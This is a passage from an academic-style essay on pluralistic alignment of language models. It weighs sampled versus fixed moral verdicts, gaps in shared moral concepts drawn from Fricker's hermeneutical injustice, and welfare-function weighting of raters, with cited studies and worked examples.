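Sorensen and colleagues accept that the randomness in distributional pluralism is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. An overseer can predict such a model's overall rates very well. If the model gives a verdict with probability 0.9, the share of 10,000 independent answers that give that verdict will usually fall within 0.6 percentage points of 90%. But the overseer can't predict which answer a particular user will get, and testing may miss rare answers. A harmful reply with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand test runs. The randomness also makes it harder to check whether a model follows its laboratory's published rules.

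A different problem with steerable models is that a request can move them much further than intended. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested whether models could follow an institution's own way of making decisions. Five models reviewed the same 600 credit applications, half of them rated good risks in the historical data, and approved between 5.5% and 68%. Grok 4.1 Fast approved 37.5%, but after feedback that this was too few compared with the historical rate of 70%, it approved 99.5%. Training can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. After Jo's model learned game-show answers, it began cutting its short stories off early.

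In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether bringing diverse views into training makes models less safe. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the replies. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and compared five ways of handling the disagreement.

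| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority view. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since discarding every disputed reply leaves very little to train on. But averaging, which leaves one rating per reply just as the majority method does, worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the disagreement seems to have carried useful information.

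Ali and colleagues found a trade-off between objectives. A model trained only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243 on toxicity, while one trained to reduce toxicity and raise emotional awareness improved by 0.159, with no significant gain in emotional awareness over the single-purpose models. The choice of raters had smaller effects. For instance, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

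Ali and colleagues did not measure consistency, and they removed randomness from the models' output before scoring it. But their experiment shows that a developer can train on the full variety of human ratings and still have a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Such a model is easier to oversee, though its answers could still lose much of the variety in those ratings.

### Why like cases should get like answers

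Some inconsistency is only an inconvenience. The moral objection to a model that samples its verdicts is that an adviser owes like answers to like cases, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If two cases are alike in every morally relevant respect, then whatever verdict is correct for one is correct for the other.
2. An adviser's verdict should depend only on the morally relevant features of a case.
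3. A random draw inside a model is not a morally relevant feature of anybody's case.
4. So an adviser should not give opposite verdicts on like cases because of a random draw.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. Even someone who thinks filial duty binds only in certain communities can accept it by treating the community as a relevant feature of the case. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the main ethical traditions all assume something similar. Deontologists require principles that apply to everyone, consequentialists need a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethicists prize integrity, which a person who changes commitments at random lacks.

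The conclusion matters because people act on advice. If one daughter hears she did wrong and another, in the same situation, hears she did right, at least one of them has been misled. The first may apologise needlessly, or the second may never make an apology she owes.

The second premise is easier to dispute. When the reasons on each side are evenly balanced, either verdict may be permissible, and tossing a coin is often fair. But this works better for decisions than for advice. When someone asks for advice, the accurate answer is that the reasons are balanced, and a confident verdict either way would misrepresent them.

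People have always received different advice depending on whom they ask. A daughter will hear one thing from her aunt and another from a nurse, but she knows whom she is asking and can allow for the aunt's views. Someone using an assistant can't tell that the verdict on her screen is one the model gives only one time in ten.

A better defence of sampling is that it spreads the risk of error. Suppose nine people in ten think the daughter did right, and there is an 80% chance that they are correct. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a 20% chance of misleading everyone. A model whose answers match the population's split misleads 10% of users if the majority is correct and 90% if it is not, so each user has a 26% chance of being misled. The fixed verdict is better for each user on average whenever the majority is more likely than not to be correct. But if the majority is mistaken,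 the fixed verdict gives everyone the same bad advice, and users who compare answers will see no disagreement to alert them. Someone especially worried about a mistake shared across millions of conversations might accept the extra six percentage points of risk.

### Ways to keep both

One reply to the argument is that a model can keep its verdicts fixed while varying how it frames them. The premises concern verdicts, and an act can be wrong for several reasons. If the model tells one daughter that she broke a promise and another that she overrode her father's wishes, both statements can be true. Machidon and colleagues' results show that verdicts and framings do not always change together in practice.

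This reply works best when people who share a verdict already differ in their reasons, and less well when a rare concept mostly supports the minority verdict. Suppose 60% of people think the daughter did right, nearly all because her father is safer, and the other 40% condemn the move because of the promise, his autonomy or filial duty. A model that always gives the majority verdict can mention the promise only as something his safety outweighs. That could still be a real use of the concept if the answer included what she owes him for breaking the promise, such as an honest explanation. Some inequality would remain, because the framing affects how a daughter tries to make amends.

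The model could also report the spread of views without sampling its own stance from it. Every user would then be told that most people think she did right because he is safer, and that a minority think she broke a promise that still bound her. Jang and colleagues' survey test suggested that ordinary assistants are better suited to this than to sampling. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds it in most general-purpose models, though models built to simulate behaviour tend to show the reverse. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a case study of economic opinions, tuned models that simulated answers roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

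A model that reports the spread of views gives up distributional pluralism for something closer to Overton pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that covering people's perspectives is no substitute for matching their frequencies. Any error in the reported shares reaches every user. If a user presses the model for its own view, it must either decline or give a verdict, and its reasons for that verdict may be as narrow as before.

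A developer who still wants sampling could have the model draw one person's whole outlook at the start of each conversation and keep to it. The model would then accept both of the linked claims or reject both in every conversation. Building such an outlook one answer at a time takes care because, as *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) points out, the order of the questions can matter. Suppose a model accepts the claim about promises half the time and then always accepts the claim about the daughter. It accepts both in 50% of conversations. If the questions come in the other order, it might accept the claim about the daughter half the time but then accept the claim about promises in only 60% of those conversations. It would then accept both in 30% of conversations, and no single population could produce both results.

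Even drawing an outlook perfectly does not ensure equal treatment. Two daughters who ask the same question in separate conversations still get opposite verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two verdicts. The probability is the same for one daughter who asks again the next day. Giving each user a permanent outlook would keep that daughter's advice consistent but worsen the inequality between users, since a single draw would then decide all the moral advice a person ever receives. The draw does less harm if the model identifies the outlook it is using and offers others, because chance then determines only the outlook that the conversation starts with.

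## Whether existing views can repair a gap in shared concepts

All three remedies take their moral concepts from people, whether through a survey, a community's writing or a list of values. They can work only if somebody already has the missing concept and developers know where to look. A concept can be missing from a model's answers for different reasons:

- Unformed: nobody has formed the concept yet.
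- Unshared: one community has the concept, but others don't know it or ignore it.
- Unvoiced: the model has learned the concept but seldom uses it.

### Who lacks the concept

Fricker's central case of hermeneutical injustice, in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, involves a concept that had not yet been formed. Carmita Wood resigned from Cornell University in 1975 after persistent sexual advances from a senior colleague. *The words that do not exist* recounts that officials rejected her claim for unemployment benefit because she had left for "personal reasons". Women at Cornell then compared their experiences and named the pattern "sexual harassment". Fricker argues that until then, even Wood couldn't make full sense of what was happening to her.

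Several philosophers replied that a group may understand its own experience well and still be unable to make others understand it. Rebecca Mason makes this point in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), and José Medina, in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Polyphonic Contextualism*, objects to attributing conceptual gaps to a whole society. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Pohlhaus uses "willful hermeneutical ignorance" to describe dominant groups' refusal to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from experience. Kristie Dotson (2012) calls a resulting harm *contributory injustice*, in which a group has the concepts it needs but can't add what it knows to common knowledge because others keep relying on prejudiced concepts.

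Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, answers that her account always allowed for unshared concepts. Her example comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips's history of Caribbean migration to Britain after the Second World War. White British people tended to ask whether the country would accept or reject the newcomers. The migrants already saw themselves as citizens, so they didn't think it was up to Britain to accept or reject them. A model that presented the cases for acceptance and rejection would look balanced, but it would leave out the migrants' concept.

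Nearly everyone understands the concept of a broken promise, so in the care-home case it is unvoiced rather than missing. *Hermeneutical Injustice: Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* argues that people can suffer hermeneutical injustice even when no concept is missing, so an unvoiced concept may also do harm.

| | Distributional | Steerable | Overton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unformed | No, because its human share is zero | Only if the model can build it from other concepts or the user describes it | No, because nobody surveyed holds the position |
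| Unshared | Only at its present low share, unless the community is the reference population | Yes, if the model has learned it and the user asks | Yes, if the survey reaches the community and the concept counts as reasonable |
| Unvoiced | Yes, up to its human share | Yes, if the user asks | Yes, if it counts as reasonable |

The same concept can belong in more than one row. For example, filial duty is unshared in a town where only some families appeal to it, and unvoiced in a model that was trained on text about it but answers in terms of comfort and safety.

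### A model of moral talk in 1970

A hypothetical language model matches American moral talk of 1970, giving each answer to every question exactly as often as people did then. A woman tells it that her supervisor comments on her body, finds excuses to touch her, and has given her the worst shifts since she refused to have dinner with him. She asks whether he is doing anything wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people in 1970 would have called his behaviour bad manners, 25% would have called it harmless flirting, 20% would have objected that he is married, and 15% would have said that the shifts are unfair. If the model reproduces these percentages exactly, the total variation distance between its answers and people's answers is zero.

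In three of the four answers he is in the wrong, but the reasons given miss much of the problem. If the problem is bad manners, an apology should settle it. If the problem is that he is married, the person he wrongs is his wife, and the objection no longer applies if he divorces. The complaint about the shifts would end if he shared them out fairly, even if he kept touching her. Under the later concept, the touching, the comments and the shifts are a single wrong against her as a worker, which she shouldn't have to endure to keep her job.

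An Overton-pluralistic model would do no better. A survey in 1970 would find only these four positions, so the model would lower its validity score if it described the pattern that women at Cornell later named "sexual harassment".

Steering is more promising. The woman could ask how a feminist or a trade unionist would see the matter, and the model might combine abuse of authority, unwanted touching and unfair treatment of women into something close to the later concept. *Speak No Evil* argues against this possibility. If Wood could have built the concept from ideas she already had, she merely failed to notice it, and that isn't hermeneutical injustice. But hers is a clear case of hermeneutical injustice, so the concept must have arisen from nothing.

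That argument seems hasty, because Wood may have had all the parts and still have been unfairly prevented from putting them together. She hadn't yet had the chance to compare her experience with other women's. A model could in principle find the pattern by reading many women's accounts, but few women are likely to have published theirs by 1970, when the experience had no name and seemed private.

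Human ratings might also help, because people can recognise a good description that they would never have produced themselves. A rater in 1970 who had been through something similar might well prefer a reply that described the pattern. Frequency matching doesn't use that ability, because it sets a target of zero for any answer nobody gave. But the model would have to produce such a reply before anyone could rate it, and raters without the experience might still prefer a reply that called it "bad manners".

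Researchers could test part of this by training a model only on text from before 1975, giving it accounts like Wood's, and checking whether it describes what the accounts have in common. They couldn't run the same test for a concept that nobody has formed yet, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

### The argument from unequal power

The 1970 model suggests a general objection to distributional pluralism:

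1. Unequal power shaped which moral concepts became common.
2. A model that matches the frequencies of people's concepts copies the result.
3. Copying an unfair result doesn't repair it.
4. So matching frequencies can't repair the gaps that unequal power has left.

Fricker argues that groups with more social power very probably contribute more than their share to the common stock of concepts. Prejudice also makes listeners discount what less powerful groups say, so fewer of those groups' ideas come into common use.

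Some evidence suggests a similar imbalance in the text available for training models. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared the strength of 7,613 languages offline with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, while Icelandic has a large amount for its roughly 320,000 speakers. About 27% of the languages, concentrated in formerly colonised regions, were above the median in strength but below it in digital presence. Khanna and Li attribute this pattern to colonial hierarchies. Present-day wealth and internet access could explain much of it, though colonial rule affected those too. The data also cover languages, not moral concepts, which can be rare even in a language that dominates the internet.

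Rarity alone doesn't show that a concept was excluded unfairly. Many communities have, for good reasons, given up the idea that a disobedient daughter damages her family's honour and deserves punishment for it. Gaps in shared concepts can also affect people who don't generally lack power. One of Fricker's examples is a character in an Ian McEwan novel, an educated white man whose stalker has not been violent. He can't make the police understand the danger because their form has no box for it. The objection therefore applies only to concepts that are rare for unfair reasons, and somebody has to establish those reasons case by case.

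A model that perfectly matches a population's existing views reproduces its gaps by definition, but it can still expose people to concepts they would not otherwise meet. In a divided society, people seldom meet concepts from outside their own group. A matched model would use the concept of filial duty at the same low rate with everyone, including people who have never spoken to anyone who believes in it. If some of them took up the concept, it would become more common among people, and developers who updated the model to match would make it more common in the model's answers too. This could slowly reduce a gap, although the model would only catch up with changes that people had already made.

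The force of the objection also depends on what one is trying to repair. When tuning has cut the promise framing from 10% of answers to 1.2%, bringing it back to 10% repairs that damage. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that matching can supply concepts people don't share, but weak against the claim that it can restore concepts the model now rarely voices.

### Choosing whom to match

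A defender of distributional pluralism can reply that developers should choose a different reference population. A model that matched feminist groups of the late 1970s would often mention sexual harassment. Changing the population can bring a concept that isn't widely shared into regular use, but developers have to know which community has it.

Matching each user to her own community would be a poor way to choose which views a model gives her. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, distinguishes six forms of hermeneutical injustice by whether the person, her own group or another group has the concept she needs. In one form, only another group has it. For example, Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican, became depressed after her son's birth, and she and her husband blamed her for it. A friend then took her to a feminist meeting, where she learned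 about postpartum depression. A model matched to her own circle would probably have agreed that she was to blame. Steering would have had its usual drawback, since she would have needed to know what to ask for.

### Covering concepts however rare they are

Developers could instead require a model to include every relevant concept that any community uses, however few people hold it. This version of Overton pluralism would include filial duty and the migrants' idea of citizenship. It would also include concepts that most people have good reason to reject, so someone would still have to judge which ones to include.

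Placing a concept under an existing category can also distort it. Pohlhaus gives the example of treating maternity leave as a kind of disability leave, which fits childbearing workers into an existing scheme when the scheme needs rethinking. Developers make a similar mistake if they merge filial duty into "loyalty" because the two look alike.

Some communities may not want their concepts spread. Fricker cites the writer Alice Walker, who grew up in the segregated American South. Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as morally "very stunted" and to treat their behaviour like the weather. Fricker suggests that keeping such an understanding within the group can be a source of solidarity, and that sharing it may be pointless or dangerous. Kay and colleagues want developers to add accounts from underrepresented groups to training data only with those groups' consent and involvement.

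### Giving some people more weight

Developers can also keep the whole population but count its members unequally. Sorensen and colleagues describe a way to do this with a jury, a group of people who each put a number on how much they value an answer. A welfare function combines the numbers into one score:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors, jᵢ is the value juror i gives the answer, and α sets how much the score favours the people worst served. At α = 0 the score is the plain average. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the score is instead the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the values. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest value any juror gives.

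Suppose nine jurors value framing A at 1.0 and framing B at 0.8, while the tenth values A at 0.1 and B at 0.9.

| Rule | Framing A | Framing B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 0.91 | 0.81 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.79 | 0.81 | B |
| Lowest value (α → ∞) | 0.10 | 0.80 | B |

The plain average of A is (9 × 1.0 + 0.1)/10, or 0.91. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 1.0⁹ × 0.1, or 0.79, because one very low value greatly reduces the product. B drops little by comparison, since nobody values it below 0.8. The winner changes from A to B at an α of about 0.92.

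Under the geometric mean, the result depends heavily on the tenth juror's exact number. A would win if that juror valued it at 0.13 instead of 0.10. If they valued it at zero, A's score would be zero however much everyone else liked it, so jurors would have a reason to exaggerate. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may use different scales, which matters a great deal when a difference of 0.03 can decide the outcome.

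The choice of welfare function affects which framing scores highest, but not how many framings the model presents. If a developer trains the model only to give the highest-scoring answer, switching to the geometric mean makes the model give B instead of A, the nine jurors' favourite.

With the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, the trained model still produces both framings. Suppose the base model gives framing A 90% of the time and framing B 10%, and the developer uses the welfare score as the reward at β = 0.1. B's share falls to 3.9% under the plain average but rises to 11.4% under the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore benefits B, but it adds no framing that the model didn't already have.

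Weighting the frequencies themselves affects rare concepts more directly. Suppose a community makes up 1% of a population, 30% of its members explain a case by filial duty, and nobody else does. The concept's overall share is 0.3%. If each member of the community counts ten times, its share in the target rises to about 2.8%. If everyone else is given zero weight, it reaches 30%, which is the same as choosing the community as the reference population. Someone has to pick the weights, and no choice of weights can raise the share of a concept that nobody uses.

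### How communities form and use their own terms

Even a well-chosen population or set of weights can't ensure that a model uses a concept as its community does. Kay and colleagues use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for erasure or distortion caused by an AI system's lack of contextual and cultural understanding. Their example is a slideshow of a time traveller's group selfies, made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors grin beside Aztec warriors. The images show varied people with one culture's expressions. The care-home reply that explained every objection by the father's feelings was similarly narrow.

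The slideshow is only one illustration, and its smiles may reflect the photographs in the training data more than any deep limit of generative models. Kay and colleagues also argue, independently of this example, that developers may fail to correct such errors even after the people affected have explained them, which Pohlhaus calls wilful ignorance. In that case, asking more people for their views may not help.

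In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied how LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan find and use concepts for their own experience. They interviewed ten people, designed a chatbot with eight (two of them interviewees), and tested it with eleven others. One interviewee had noticed her feelings for female classmates in elementary school but had no words for them until she found lesbian communities online. Users of anonymous chat apps there would first ask which category she belonged to. Another interviewee had thought of himself as gay but reconsidered after he began dating a trans man and read about what "gay", "bisexual" and "pansexual" mean.

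Many of the people around one non-binary interviewee didn't share the concept of asexuality, and the interviewee could find hardly any supportive comments outside their own circle. The interviewee described arguing with strangers online as giving free lessons to people who don't care. Their close friends came to understand only after long explanations and years of hearing about the interviewee's life.

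The chatbot, Queerbot, was built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could look up relevant passages in a collection of gender theory, books, films, forums and articles by local community members. Participants contributed some of this material. The chatbot could therefore offer concepts that users hadn't named. When one participant discussed an unpleasant encounter, it raised the term "misogyny", which the participant hadn't used but found helpful for thinking further.

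Chen and colleagues conclude that Queerbot helped people interpret their experiences, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary assistant, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from the community's material. The word "misogyny" was surely in Gemini's vocabulary already, so that example is better evidence that a chatbot can bring up a familiar concept at the right moment than that it can supply one that people don't yet share.

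Many participants found short labels too crude for their identities and preferred the chatbot's longer descriptions, though one said that living in today's society still required some labels. A model that merely used a community's labels more often could miss much of what its members want to express.

### A concept away from its community

A model that learns a concept from text is no longer in conversation with the people who use that concept. Goetze draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a term has a definite meaning only if a community agrees on when to apply it. In Goetze's example, the last member of an indigenous culture lives among neighbours who don't share his way of understanding hunting. At first he knows exactly what his concepts mean. But with nobody to confirm or correct his use of them, he may gradually stop understanding them.

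Toole's *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression* (2019) presents Pohlhaus's view that concepts "do not stand independently of experience". People use concepts to make sense of their experiences and revise them when they stop working. A model trained on a community's past writing has a record of how that community used its concepts, but no experience of its own that would show when a concept needs revising.

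However, people can learn concepts from others. Toole recalls a college recruiter who came to offer her a scholarship, handed her a packet and left at once, apparently surprised by how light-skinned she was. Years later she learned the word "colorism", which means discrimination by skin tone among people of the same race. She then understood the encounter and began to notice colorism elsewhere, such as in the lightening of black actresses' skin on magazine covers. Toole had the experience before she learned the word, but judges and employers who have never been sexually harassed also learn to recognise harassment. Pohlhaus's charge of wilful ignorance depends on this kind of learning being possible, since people can refuse to use a concept only if they are capable of learning it.

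A concept can probably keep its meaning outside its community as long as members can still correct how others use it. Filial duty shows why that correction has to continue. Chen and colleagues cite Yeh's idea of reciprocal filial piety, in which duties to parents coexist with children's autonomy through mutual care and respect. A model that learned filial duty mainly from older texts might treat it as obedience and condemn the daughter for the move. Someone who understands it as reciprocal might ask whether she still visits and cares for her father, and whether he has considered how looking after him at home would affect her.
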